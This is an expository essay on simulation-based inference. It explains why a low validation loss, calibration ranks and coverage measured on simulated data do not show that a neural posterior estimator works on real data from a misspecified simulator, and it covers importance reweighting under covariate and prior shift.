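# Why a low validation loss does not certify a learned model on data its assumed generative process did not produce

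## Models trained and tested on an assumed generative process

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable weights. Training fits the weights to examples so that the function predicts a target from an input. Practitioners then score the model on examples not used in training. The average penalty on these held-out examples is the *validation loss*, and lower is better. In most applications the examples are real-world data, such as labeled photographs or doctors' records of patient outcomes, but in many scientific applications they come from a simulator. An astronomer or neuroscientist writes the simulator, runs it thousands of times, trains a neural network on the output, checks the network on further runs, and only then applies it to real measurements. Some networks that fill in missing table entries are developed the same way, using a program that generates artificial tables.

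The program and the rule for choosing its settings form an *assumed generative process*, a hypothesis about how the real data arise. A low validation loss shows that the network does well if the hypothesis is true. Whether it shows anything about real data depends on why people trust held-out examples.

### Why held-out real data earn trust

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes the whole field as depending on one simple trick, splitting data into a part for training and a part for testing. The trick is old, and Woody Bledsoe may have been the first to use it. He had characters handwritten by 50 people, trained a recognition program on 40 of the writers, tested it on the other 10, and found an error rate of about 60 percent. Although the rate was high, he could use it to estimate roughly how the program would perform on another new writer.

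What Bledsoe was estimating now has a standard definition. The *risk* of a model, as Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, define it, is its average loss under the deployment distribution, meaning the distribution of cases the model will meet in use:

R(f) = E[ L(Y, f(X)) ]

Here X is the input, Y the true outcome, f the model and L the loss, and the expectation is over the deployment distribution. Nobody has the whole distribution, so the expected loss can only be estimated by averaging the loss over a finite sample. On the training sample, that average is usually too low because the model was fitted to those cases. On a sample from the deployment distribution that was not used to build the model, the average is an unbiased estimate and differs from the expected loss only by sampling error.

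Practitioners usually divide their data into three sets: training data to fit the model, validation data to guide choices such as when to stop training, and test data to evaluate the model after those choices are made. Baygin and colleagues stress the difference between validation and test data, because a score used to choose a model is biased in that model's favor. But if both sets come from the same assumed generative process, neither can be used to measure how the model performs on data that process did not produce.

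If k models are fixed in advance and tested on n independent held-out cases, then with high probability the gap between measured and true error rate is at most of order √(log k / n) for all of the models at once. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) contrasts this bound with what happens when researchers keep consulting the same test set and use each score to develop the next model. In the worst case, the gap can then grow to order √(k / n). Certifying a model requires a bound of this kind, which limits the error on the inputs the model will actually meet. The bound requires no theory of why the model works and no knowledge of its internals, but it holds only if the held-out cases are drawn from the distribution of interest.

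This premise is easy to break without noticing. Baygin and colleagues take the case of 600 short stretches of brain recording from 30 people. If the model is meant for new patients, the data contain only 30 independent cases. An analyst who shuffles the 600 stretches and splits them at random will have the same people in both the training and test sets. Repeating the random split can give nearly the same inflated score each time, but no number of repetitions will show how well the model works on new patients.

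Even with a careful split, held-out data show only how well a model does on data from the same source. Hardt and Recht describe how researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labeled images, by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model was substantially less accurate on the new images, though models that did better on the old test set also did better on the new one. Hardt and Recht conclude that generalization, in the sense the theory supports, means doing well on more data from the same source, and that good performance on data from elsewhere is a different matter. Held-out real data are at least a sample of the world, and results on them can be trusted where the deployed model meets cases of the same kind.

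### Inferring parameters from simulations

All this requires the right answers for the held-out cases, and in much of science nobody has them. For example, physicists want to infer the masses of two merging black holes from the faint gravitational-wave signal that detectors on Earth record, but no second instrument can weigh the black holes to check the result. *Simulation-Based Inference* (Deistler, Boelts and colleagues, 2025) works through a simplified version of this problem, training on 75,000 simulated mergers whose masses the program picked.

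The paper explains the method with a simpler example. A person throws a ball with a fixed force at an unknown angle θ, and an observer measures the distance x at which it lands. The tailwind varies and the measurement is imprecise, so the same angle gives different measured distances on different throws. The task is to infer the angle from the distance, and it has four components.

The *prior*, p(θ), is a probability distribution over angles that expresses what one believes before measuring anything; Deistler and colleagues use a bell curve cut off at 0 and 90 degrees. The *simulator* is a program that accepts an angle, picks a random wind and a random measurement error, and returns a distance. The *likelihood*, p(x | θ), is the probability density of each distance given the angle. Every run of the simulator is a draw from the likelihood, yet for most scientific simulators nobody can calculate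 the density itself, because that would mean summing over every hidden random event inside the program. Finally, the *posterior*, p(θ | x), is the distribution over angles once the distance is known. Bayes' theorem connects them:

p(θ | x) = p(θ) p(x | θ) / p(x)

For a throw of 13 meters, the posterior has two peaks, because a low throw and a high throw can both land there, while one at an angle in between goes too far.

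The denominator p(x) is the *prior predictive distribution*, the distribution of data obtained by drawing a parameter from the prior and running the simulator on it. When the data are large, as with a telescope image or a long recording, practitioners often replace them with a short vector called a *summary statistic*. They may choose the statistic by hand or train a network to compute it.

*Simulation-based inference* methods approximate the posterior by running the simulator, without evaluating the likelihood. The most direct of them is *neural posterior estimation* (NPE).

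1. Draw a parameter θ from the prior.
2. Run the simulator at θ to obtain a data set x, and reduce x to a summary statistic if it is large.
3. Repeat until there are M pairs (θᵢ, xᵢ).
4. Take a network q that accepts a data set and outputs a probability distribution over parameters, and adjust its weights to minimize −(1/M) Σ log q(θᵢ | xᵢ).

The loss in step 4 is low when the network puts high density on the parameter that generated the data. Dax, Heimel and Louppe (2026), in *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning*, explain how this produces posteriors even though the training set contains none. Each θᵢ is one draw from the correct posterior for its own xᵢ. A single draw gives little information about a posterior, but similar data sets have similar posteriors, so a network trained on enough pairs can interpolate between them. For the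 ball, Deistler and colleagues used 1,000 pairs. Their trained network then returned a posterior for each of three throws, of 13, 15 and 16 meters, without further simulation. This reuse is the main attraction of the method, which practitioners call *amortized* inference because the computation used in training is spread over all later uses.

*Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (Khoo, Prangle and colleagues, 2026) traces the fragility of neural posterior estimation to the fact that its training inputs follow the prior predictive distribution. The procedure uses no real measurements at any step.

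### What validation on simulated data confirms

Deistler and colleagues recommend splitting the simulated pairs into training, validation and test sets, as with real data. By ordinary standards, this provides excellent validation. Every label is exact because the program set the parameter. If the simulator takes little compute, the held-out sample can be as large as needed, so n in the bound above is no longer a constraint. Researchers can also avoid overusing a test set by generating a new one for every model.

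The argument now depends entirely on the remaining premise, the one about the source. With real held-out data, an analyst can defend this premise by describing how the data were collected. With simulated data, it is a scientific hypothesis, and often one that the people who proposed it regard as a simplification. A million simulated test cases have the same limitation as the 600 brain recordings. They give a very precise estimate of the model's performance, but only on data from the simulator.

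Simulation-based methods commonly assume that the simulator accurately reflects the process behind the real data, but *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Kelly et al., 2025) notes that this assumption often fails. A low validation loss does not reveal the failure. It shows only that the network performs well on data from the assumed simulator. The loss depends on the network, the prior and the simulator. Real data do not enter the calculation, so the loss would be the same whatever process had produced them. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt et al., 2024) observes that even optimal convergence in training does not imply correct inference in the real world when there is a *simulation gap*, a difference between the distribution of simulated data and that of real data. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based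 Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) makes the same point, which seems undisputed in this literature.

Suppose the simulator for the thrown ball allows only light tailwinds, and a gust carries a real ball farther than the simulator could send it from any angle in the prior. The network's validation loss stays as low as before, because it is computed only on simulated throws.

If a simulator encodes well-tested laws, a network's success on simulated data can be strong evidence that it will succeed on real data. But that evidence comes from whatever supports the laws. The validation loss supports only the claim that the network is accurate if the simulator is right, since it does not test whether the simulator is right.

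A simulator suffers from *misspecification* when no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the real data. This failure differs from three better-known kinds of mismatch between a model's training data and the data it later meets. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes while the distribution of the target given the input stays the same. Under *prior shift*, the distribution of the target changes while the distribution of inputs given the target stays the same. Under *concept shift*, the relation between input and target changes. A hospital's model faces covariate shift as the patient population ages, but it was trained on records of real patients. Data from a misspecified simulator may never have matched the real process, even at the time of training.

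### A Gaussian example

In a small enough problem, the network's output can be compared with the exact posterior. *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism* (Ward et al., 2022) uses such a problem, taken from earlier work by Frazier and colleagues. The task is to infer the mean of a Gaussian distribution from the sample mean and sample variance of 100 draws, assuming that the true variance is 1. A simpler version drops the sample variance.

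N(m, v) denotes the Gaussian with mean m and variance v. The prior for the parameter θ is N(0, 1), and a data set consists of 100 independent draws from N(θ, 1). The network takes the sample mean x̄ as its summary statistic and returns the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian posterior over θ.

The exact posterior follows from a rule about precision, which is the reciprocal of variance. When prior and likelihood are both Gaussian, the posterior is Gaussian too, and its precision is the sum of theirs, as the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives. The prior contributes a precision of 1 and each of the 100 draws contributes another 1, for a total of 101. The posterior variance is therefore 1/101, and the standard deviation is 1/√101, or about 0.0995. The posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the sample mean with the precisions as weights, a formula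 that *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) gives for any number of observations:

posterior mean = (1/101) × 0 + (100/101) × x̄ = (100/101) x̄

The prior thus has the same effect as one extra observation at zero. If the sample mean is 0.5, the posterior mean is about 0.495, and the central 95 percent of the posterior runs from about 0.300 to 0.690.

Under the assumed model, reducing the data to x̄ loses no relevant information, because the posterior given all 100 numbers depends on them only through their mean. The network should output a mean of 0.990x̄ and a standard deviation of 0.0995 for every data set. That standard deviation depends on the assumption that each draw has variance 1. The network cannot detect a different variance, because its input does not include the spread of the 100 numbers.

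The range of inputs in training follows from the prior predictive distribution of x̄, which is N(0, 1.01). Its variance is the prior variance plus the 1/100 that comes from averaging 100 draws. About 95 percent of simulated data sets have a sample mean between −1.97 and 1.97, and fewer than one in a million has a sample mean more than 5 away from zero, so a validation set of 10,000 simulated pairs will almost certainly contain no such case. A validation set simulated with variance 1 will never contain a data set from a process with variance 4, however many pairs it has. A network that reproduces the exact posterior to three decimals will therefore get the same near-perfect validation score whether the real readings have variance 1 or variance 4.

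## What a validation loss and a calibration test measure on simulated data

Writing out the average behind the network's near-perfect validation score makes clear what that score measures. The validation loss L̂ is the average of −log q(θ | x) over n held-out simulated pairs, where q(θ | x) is the density that the network gives to the parameter. As n grows, L̂ approaches an expected loss:

L(q) = E[ −log q(θ | x) ], where θ is a draw from p(θ) and x is a draw from p(x | θ)

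Both distributions belong to the assumed generative process.

An analyst interested in real measurements would prefer to average over p*(x), the distribution of real data. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* explains that nobody trains on p*(x) because real data sets are often too few to average over, and nobody can sample the exact posterior for each of them. Practitioners therefore use the prior predictive distribution p(x) instead, which tacitly assumes that p(x) and p*(x) are the same.

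### How precise the average is

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample average is likely to lie from its expectation. For a loss between 0 and 1 and n independent examples, *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) gives it in this form:

P( |L̂ − L| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2ε²n)

Any two of the sample size, the margin ε and the confidence level determine the third. With 10,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, ε = √(ln 40 / 20,000), or about 0.014. With a million examples at the same confidence, ε falls to about 0.0014.

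When the examples are simulated, the margin of 0.014 applies only to the expected loss on simulated data. The inequality does not restrict the expected loss on real data, which could be anywhere between 0 and 1.

The inequality does not apply directly to the loss in neural posterior estimation, because −log q grows without bound as q approaches zero. It does apply to bounded quantities, such as the fraction of cases in which a network's 95 percent interval misses the true parameter. For the unbounded loss, analysts can often use an ordinary standard error. In the Gaussian example, the loss of the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.71 nats (the unit of a loss computed with natural logarithms) across cases, and 10,000 pairs again determine its average to within about 0.014 nats.

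### Why the number is hard to read

Even on simulated data, a precisely measured loss does not reveal how close the network is to the exact posterior. To see why, add and subtract log p(θ | x) inside the expectation:

−log q(θ | x) = log [ p(θ | x) / q(θ | x) ] − log p(θ | x)

Drawing θ from the prior and then x from the simulator gives the same joint distribution as drawing x from p(x) and then θ from the exact posterior p(θ | x). So the average can run over θ first, with x held fixed. The first term then averages to the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the exact posterior to the network's, which is zero if the two agree and positive otherwise. The second averages to the *entropy* H of the exact posterior, a measure of its spread. Averaging both over x gives

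L(q) = E[ KL( p(θ | x) ‖ q(θ | x) ) ] + E[ H( p(θ | x) ) ], where x is a draw from p(x)

The first term is the network's error. The second is the lowest loss any network could reach, so it does not depend on the network.

In the Gaussian example the constant is easy to compute. The exact posterior always has variance 1/101, so its entropy is ½ ln(2πe/101), or about −0.889 nats. (A density that is narrow enough has negative entropy.) In most applications nobody knows the constant, because computing it requires the exact posterior density. Dax and colleagues mention that one could estimate it if the likelihood were tractable, but the estimate would usually be noisy and take an enormous amount of computation.

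Suppose the network in the Gaussian example has a validation loss of −0.85. Subtracting the constant gives an average divergence of about 0.04 nats, but an analyst who doesn't know the constant can't tell whether −0.85 is close to optimal. The loss also depends on the units of θ, so a low value is not a good sign in itself. If θ is a length and the analyst switches from meters to centimeters, every density falls by a factor of 100 and the loss rises by ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, though the network is just as accurate.

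Knowing the constant would still not show which error a network makes, because different errors can produce the same loss. In the Gaussian example, a network whose posterior standard deviation is 17 percent too small has a loss of about −0.85, and so does one whose standard deviation is 24 percent too large. The first network's 95 percent intervals contain the true parameter about 90 percent of the time, and the second's about 98 percent. A scientist who wants to avoid ruling out the true value would much prefer the second network, but could not identify it from the loss.

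The loss is still useful for comparing networks and detecting overfitting. When an analyst compares two networks on the same simulated data, the constant cancels, so the difference in loss is the difference in average divergence. A validation loss that climbs above the training loss is a sign of overfitting, which is especially harmful here. Dax and colleagues point out that each simulated data set usually appears in training only once, with a single parameter value, so a network that memorizes the pairs will collapse its posterior onto that value. The posterior is then wrong even for the training data, because other parameter values could have produced the same data.

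### Inputs that hardly affect the loss

The decomposition weights the divergence at each x by the prior predictive density p(x). A network that matched the exact posterior everywhere would minimize the loss under any weights that were positive at every x. Real networks have limited capacity and training data, so the weights affect where they fit well. Dax and colleagues note that weighting by p(x) concentrates training on typical data sets and gives rare ones little influence, even when the rare ones are of most scientific interest.

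The suppression is strong in the Gaussian example. The sample mean x̄ has prior predictive distribution N(0, 1.01), so it lies more than 6 from zero with probability about 2.4 in a billion. An analyst who simulates a million validation data sets has about a 1 in 420 chance of seeing even one such case.

Suppose a network returns the exact posterior whenever x̄ is between −6 and 6. Above 6 it returns a posterior centered on 2, and below −6 one centered on −2, both with the usual standard deviation of 0.0995. Just beyond x̄ = 6, the exact posterior mean is about 5.94, so the network is wrong by about 40 posterior standard deviations, a divergence of about 784 nats. The probability that x̄ falls outside the range from −6 to 6 is only 2.4 in a billion, so these errors add roughly two millionths of a nat to the expected loss. A sample of a million pairs would almost certainly contain no such x̄,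 and the measured loss would then be unchanged.

Sample means beyond 6 are rare only under the assumed process. If a miscalibrated instrument adds 7 to every reading, about 84 percent of the real sample means will lie beyond 6. Most of the scientist's results will then come from a range where the network was neither trained nor validated, and networks often generalize poorly to such inputs.

### Simulation-based calibration

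Because the loss is hard to read, practitioners add tests that have a known correct result. The best known is *simulation-based calibration* (SBC), which Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, developed from a 2006 method by Cook, Gelman and Rubin. The older method could report errors in software that was working correctly, because it treated quantiles computed from a finite sample as continuous numbers. SBC uses ranks:

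1. Draw a parameter θ̃ from the prior.
2. Run the simulator at θ̃ to obtain a data set x̃.
3. Give x̃ to the network and draw L values from the posterior it returns.
4. Count how many of the L values are smaller than θ̃. This count is the rank of θ̃, a whole number from 0 to L.
5. Repeat these steps N times and test whether the ranks are uniform, with each number from 0 to L equally frequent.

The test works even when the exact posterior for x̃ is unknown, because θ̃ is itself one draw from it. If the network also returns the exact posterior, θ̃ and the L values are L + 1 independent draws from the same distribution, so θ̃ is equally likely to take any position among them.

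The calibration test needs repeated simulations because, in a single one, a correct posterior may miss the true parameter by chance and a badly inflated posterior may contain it. Talts and colleagues therefore draw many parameters from the prior, arguing that the prior specifies which parameter values matter.

The shape of the rank histogram also indicates what is wrong. If the posteriors are too narrow, the true parameter falls outside the bulk of the draws too often, and the ranks pile up at both ends in a ∪ shape. If the posteriors are too wide, the ranks cluster in the middle in a ∩ shape. Posteriors that are too low push the ranks up, and posteriors that are too high push them down. For the Gaussian network with a standard deviation 17 percent too small, the true parameter falls below the 1 percent quantile of the network's posterior in about 2.7 percent of cases, which a test with 10,000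 repetitions would easily detect.

Talts and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on several faulty analyses. It showed that a fast approximation algorithm gave badly wrong posteriors for the slope in a simple linear regression, and that a standard sampling algorithm was biased on a model of test results from eight schools. In a spatial model of HIV prevalence in Kenya, the error was too small to see in a histogram of 1,000 ranks but was visible in a plot of their cumulative distribution.

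Their "Misspecified Prior" case tests a mismatch between the simulation code and the fitting code, though its title could suggest a misspecified simulator. They drew regression coefficients from a prior with standard deviation 10 but fitted the model with a prior of standard deviation 1, and the histogram was clearly ∪-shaped. If the simulation and the fit had used the same wrong prior, the ranks would have been uniform.

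### Expected coverage and overconfident posteriors

*Coverage* is the fraction of cases in which an interval contains the true value. For a network that returns posteriors, an analyst chooses a credibility level such as 95 percent and finds, for each simulated data set, the smallest region that holds 95 percent of the network's posterior probability. The *expected coverage* is the probability that this region contains the parameter that generated the data:

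expected coverage = E[ 1 if θ lies in the region computed from x, otherwise 0 ], where θ is a draw from p(θ) and x is a draw from p(x | θ)

The analyst estimates expected coverage by simulating pairs and counting how often the credible region contains the true parameter. For the exact posterior, expected coverage equals the credibility level. If it is below that level, the network is *overconfident* on average, and if it is above, the network is *conservative*. Since each case counts as 0 or 1, Hoeffding's inequality applies, and 10,000 simulated pairs determine the coverage to within about 0.014.

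*A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021), the largest early study of coverage in this field, argues that scientists should care more about overconfidence than about overall accuracy. Science advances by ruling out hypotheses, and a credible region that is too small may rule out the truth, whereas one that is too large only keeps some false values. Common measures of accuracy do not distinguish between these two errors. In one demonstration, a classifier trained to tell approximate posterior samples from exact ones gave the same score, 0.7, to an overconfident approximation and a conservative one.

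Hermans and colleagues tested neural posterior estimation and several other methods on seven problems, from an artificial benchmark to inferring black-hole masses from gravitational waves. They varied the number of training simulations from 1,024 to 131,072. For methods that train one network for all data sets, they measured coverage on at least 5,000 new simulated pairs, enough for a margin of error of about 0.02.

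Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence was usually worse with few simulations, but using many did not guarantee that a method would avoid it. Averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks consistently raised coverage above that of the average single network, though some of these ensembles were still overconfident. Methods that fit a posterior to one particular data set tended to do worse and were much harder to check. Hermans and colleagues had to repeat the fitting procedure on 300 simulated data sets. This check has a margin of error of about 0.08, and it tests the procedure, not the particular posterior that a scientist will use.

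These results do not cover every method in use today. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026), which revisits the study, notes that score-based methods and other types of generative model came to the field later. But the study shows that overconfidence can occur even with a perfect simulator, since Hermans and colleagues assumed throughout that the simulator matched reality. They describe the gap between simulation and reality as a separate problem.

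An analyst who finds overconfidence can partly correct it by reporting a region with a higher nominal level. For the Gaussian network with a standard deviation 17 percent too small, the nominal 98 percent interval contains the truth about 95 percent of the time. The size of this correction is estimated from simulated data, so it is right only where the simulator is right.

### Wrong posteriors that pass

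A network that returns the prior for every input passes both tests without learning anything from the data. In SBC, θ̃ and the L values are then independent draws from the prior, so the ranks are uniform. Coverage is also perfect, since a region that holds 95 percent of the prior contains 95 percent of parameters drawn from it. Hermans and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend also measuring how much information the posterior adds to the prior.

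This network is easy to detect from its validation loss. In the Gaussian example, returning the prior gives a loss of 1.419 nats, against −0.889 for the exact posterior. Analysts can usually compute the prior's loss, because they chose the prior, but not the exact posterior's. A loss far below the prior's therefore shows that the network has learned something from the simulated data, but not how much remains to be learned.

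*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2023) showed that SBC can detect a network that ignores its data by ranking a quantity that depends on both the parameter and the data. The standard test ranks the parameter alone. When the network returns the prior, the ranks are too high for some data sets and too low for others, and the two errors cancel. In the Gaussian example, one could prevent this by ranking θ when x̄ is positive and −θ when it is negative. A network that returned the prior would then produce too many high ranks in both cases.

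Modrák and colleagues recommend ranking the likelihood of the data. On a two-dimensional Gaussian problem with three observations, this detected a posterior equal to the prior within a handful of simulations, and one that ignored only the first observation within about 20. When the posterior ignored one of 20 observations, the evidence against it was still weak after 1,000 simulations, because it was close to the correct posterior. Ranking the likelihood also detected posteriors with the wrong correlation between the two parameters, which the standard test missed because it ranks each parameter separately. Users of neural posterior estimation often cannot rank the likelihood, since most of their simulators have no computable likelihood, but they can use other data-dependent quantities, such as the sign rule above.

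A fault can also be too local to show up in an average. In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) studied a model of 50 groups with five observations each, written in two mathematically equivalent ways. Ordinary SBC with 500 repetitions detected no problem with a standard sampling algorithm on either version. Yet the algorithm was miscalibrated on one version when the groups differed greatly and the noise was small, and on the other when the groups were similar and the noise was large. The algorithm's own warnings had indicated a problem in this example, but neural networks have no comparable warnings.

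The variant that exposed these faults, *posterior SBC*, tests inference near one observed data set. It draws parameters from the posterior for that data set instead of from the prior, and simulates a new data set from each. It then computes a second posterior from the observed and simulated data together and ranks each parameter within it. If the inference is correct, the ranks are again uniform. With a trained network, this takes seconds if the network accepts data sets of different sizes. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) describes such a check as often more relevant than ordinary SBC once the real data are available. Because the test uses a real observation, a network that behaves inconsistently near that observation may fail it. But the new data sets still come from the assumed simulator, so a correct computation for a wrong model will pass.

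Recent work has found other gaps in coverage tests. *Coverage is not enough* (2026), a talk on inference in cosmology, reports that a network can pass these tests even when its posteriors have systematic errors in the tails or are wrong for individual data sets. Lipp et al. (2026), in *Generalizing Coverage Plots for Simulation-Based Inference*, conclude that expected coverage is not, in general, a reliable indicator of fit. Their proposed replacement requires an estimate of the ratio between the network's posterior and the exact one. Because this ratio can be estimated from simulations, the replacement can detect more computational errors without real data, but it does not test the simulator.

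### The blind spot that the tests share

The loss, the ranks and the coverage are different functions of the same simulated pairs. Ordinary SBC and expected coverage therefore give almost no weight to the inputs that the loss neglects. In the Gaussian example, a network whose intervals always missed the truth when x̄ was beyond 6 or −6 would lower its expected coverage by about 2.4 billionths. The following values, calculated for that example, compare five networks:

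| Network's output | Validation loss (nats) | Coverage of 95% intervals | Histogram of ranks of θ |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Exact posterior | −0.889 | 95% | Uniform |
| Standard deviation 17% too small | −0.85 | 90% | ∪ shape |
| Standard deviation 24% too large | −0.85 | 98% | ∩ shape |
| The prior, whatever the data | 1.419 | 95% | Uniform |
| Exact posterior, but wrong by 40 or more standard deviations when x̄ is beyond ±6 | −0.889 | 95% | Uniform |

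The loss and the calibration tests each reveal some differences between the networks that the other does not. Coverage distinguishes the second network from the third, and the loss reveals the fourth network's flaw. No measure in the table distinguishes the fifth network from the first.

An analyst can make errors at rare parameter values easier to detect by simulating more cases there. *Trustworthy scientific inference with generative models* (2025) describes a diagnostic that draws parameters from any chosen distribution, simulates data from each, and records whether the resulting region contains the parameter. A classifier trained on these records then estimates the coverage at each parameter value. In the Gaussian example, the analyst could find the fifth network's error by simulating many data sets at θ = 7.

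Regions from a Bayesian posterior are guaranteed to have the right coverage only on average over the prior. At θ = 7, even the exact posterior's 95 percent interval contains the true value only about 89 percent of the time, because the prior pulls the estimate toward zero. An analyst who expected 95 percent coverage there would reject a network that reproduced the posterior exactly.

Choosing the parameters freely can generate every kind of data that the simulator can produce, but no other kind. In the Gaussian example, no value of θ yields readings with variance 4. Talts and colleagues therefore limit their claim to computation and warn that SBC cannot guarantee "that the model will be rich enough to capture the truth at all". Modrák and colleagues also state that SBC cannot reveal a discrepancy between the model and the process that produced the real data.

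Modrák and colleagues prove a theorem about an ideal calibration test, which ranks the ratio of the exact posterior density to the network's density over unlimited simulations. A network passes if and only if its posterior equals the exact one except on a set of cases with probability zero under the assumed joint distribution. No one can run this test, because it requires the exact posterior. If it could be run, it would detect the fifth network's error, because sample means beyond 6 are very rare but still have positive probability. Data that the simulator cannot produce at any parameter value, such as the ball carried too far by a gust, have probability zero, so the network could return any posterior on them and still pass.

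## Covariate shift and prior shift: reweighting the validation loss

An analyst can sometimes correct for a difference between the validation data and the data the model is used on, if one part of the distribution has stayed the same and the analyst knows which. Running more calibration tests on simulated data cannot make this correction. The two best-understood cases are covariate shift and prior shift. Both are familiar from real data, for example when a hospital adopts a model that another hospital validated on records from different patients.

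Let p be the distribution of the validation examples and p* the distribution in deployment. The joint distribution of an input x and a target y factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

Covariate shift changes p(x) and leaves p(y | x) fixed, while prior shift changes p(y) and leaves p(x | y) fixed. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, link the choice between them to cause and effect. Pneumonia causes the shadows on a chest X-ray, so an epidemic makes pneumonia more common without changing how it looks on an X-ray. This is a prior shift. Covariate shift is a more natural assumption when the inputs cause the outcome. Choosing between them requires this kind of background knowledge because unlabeled inputs are not enough to determine which shift has occurred, as Tasche (2023) notes in *Invariance assumptions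 for class distribution estimation*.

### The weighted loss

The expected loss in deployment is an average over p*, but the labeled examples come from p. Multiplying and dividing by p(x, y) turns one average into the other:

R* = Σ p*(x, y) L(y, f(x)) = Σ p(x, y) · [p*(x, y) / p(x, y)] · L(y, f(x)) = E[ w(x, y) L(y, f(x)) ], where (x, y) is a draw from p

For continuous variables, integrals replace the sums. The ratio w is the *importance weight*. Under covariate shift, the factor p(y | x) cancels and leaves w = p*(x) / p(x). Under prior shift, p(x | y) cancels and leaves w = p*(y) / p(y). The analyst multiplies the loss on each of the n validation examples by its weight and averages:

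L̂_w = (1/n) Σ wᵢ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

With correct weights, the reweighted validation loss is an unbiased estimate of the deployment loss, even though it uses no deployment labels. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) gives the same derivation and extends it to cross-validation, which repeats the training-validation split several times.

The derivation divides by p(x, y), so p must be positive wherever p* is. This is the *support condition*. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) gives the example of a heart failure data set that includes only men, which no weights can make resemble the general population. For prior shift with a finite set of classes, the condition means that the validation distribution must include every class found in deployment.

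An analyst cannot tell from the weighted average that the condition has failed. If 5 percent of deployed cases belong to a group that is absent from the validation data, the average omits that group's errors, and the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher. The thrown ball that a gust carries beyond the simulator's range is one such case, because the validation set has no example like it to weight more heavily.

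### A change in the mix of inputs

Suppose a classifier misclassifies 2 percent of cases in group A and 20 percent in group B. The validation data are 90 percent group A and 10 percent group B, so the overall error rate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 percent. In deployment the mix is 40 percent A and 60 percent B. If the distribution of cases within each group stays the same, the overall error rate rises to 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 20 = 12.8 percent. The error rate within each group has not changed, so the increase can be predicted from the validation data and the deployment mix.

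The weights are 0.4/0.9 = 0.444 for group A and 0.6/0.1 = 6 for group B. In a typical sample of 1,000 validation cases, the classifier makes 18 errors among 900 cases from A and 20 errors among 100 cases from B. The weighted error rate is (18 × 0.444 + 20 × 6)/1,000, or 12.8 percent.

This estimate is much less precise than an ordinary average of 1,000 cases, because it depends mostly on the 100 cases from B. A common measure of the loss in precision is the *effective sample size*, which *FOSSIL* (2025) traces to Kish's work on survey sampling in the 1960s:

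n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size equals n when the weights are equal, and here it is 1,000² / (900 × 0.444² + 100 × 6²), or about 265. The formula is a rule of thumb because it uses only the weights. Its result is somewhat too high here because the errors are concentrated in the group with the large weight. The standard error of the weighted estimate is about 2.7 percentage points, roughly the same as from 160 labeled cases drawn from the new mix.

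The bounds used to certify a model still hold for the weighted loss, but they are looser. If the weighted loss lies between 0 and 6, the margin in Hoeffding's inequality is six times as wide as for a loss between 0 and 1. With 10,000 validation cases and 95 percent confidence, it rises from 0.014 to about 0.08. That is a weak guarantee for a model with an error rate of 12.8 percent, but it applies to the cases the model will be used on.

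Analysts often try to regain precision by shrinking the largest weights. Kimura and Hino describe one such method, which raises every weight to a power between 0 and 1 and accepts some bias in return for stability. With a power of one half, the weights in the example become 0.667 and 2.45, and the effective sample size rises from 265 to about 714. But when the weights are rescaled to average 1, the estimated error rate falls to about 7.2 percent, which is much too low. Methods like this were designed mainly for training, where a stable fit may justify some bias.

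In the example the group proportions are known. With dozens of continuous inputs, the analyst must estimate the ratio p*(x)/p(x), for instance by training a second classifier to distinguish validation inputs from deployment inputs. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and its probabilities are accurate, the odds it gives for deployment equal the ratio. Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, divide the error of the reweighted loss estimate into sampling noise, which more validation data reduce, and bias from wrong weights, which remains however many labeled examples there are. Kimura and Hino also mention experiments by Kouw and Loog in which several weighted estimates consistently fell below the true expected error.

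Astronomers face this problem when they estimate the redshift of quasars, the bright centers of distant galaxies. Redshift indicates distance, but measuring it accurately requires a spectrum, which is expensive, so most quasars have only brightness measurements through a set of filters. *Tabular foundation models for the estimation of probabilistic quasar photometric redshifts* (Valença, Nakazono et al., 2026) tests eleven methods on 13,538 quasars with known redshifts. These quasars are not a random sample, because astronomers choose which objects to observe in detail by brightness, color and scientific priority. The paper therefore also reports weighted scores, using 121,626 quasar candidates without spectra to represent the population of interest.

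One of their methods was TabPFN 2.5, a network pretrained on synthetic tables that predicts labels for a new table without further training. It was best or statistically tied for best on every measure, although a model trained on the survey itself had a slightly lower mean loss on one unweighted density score. The scores were computed on real quasars, so their validity does not depend on whether the synthetic tables resembled astronomical data. The weighted scores do depend on the covariate-shift assumption that quasars with the same measurements have the same distribution of redshifts, whether or not anyone has taken their spectra.

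A bound derived from an assumption about the shift can fail if that assumption is wrong. Enabe and Provasi derived a bound on the deployment loss and tested it on real tabular data. In one test, the bound held less often than guaranteed. How often it held varied across splits of the data with the size of a shift in the labels that the covariate-shift assumption rules out.

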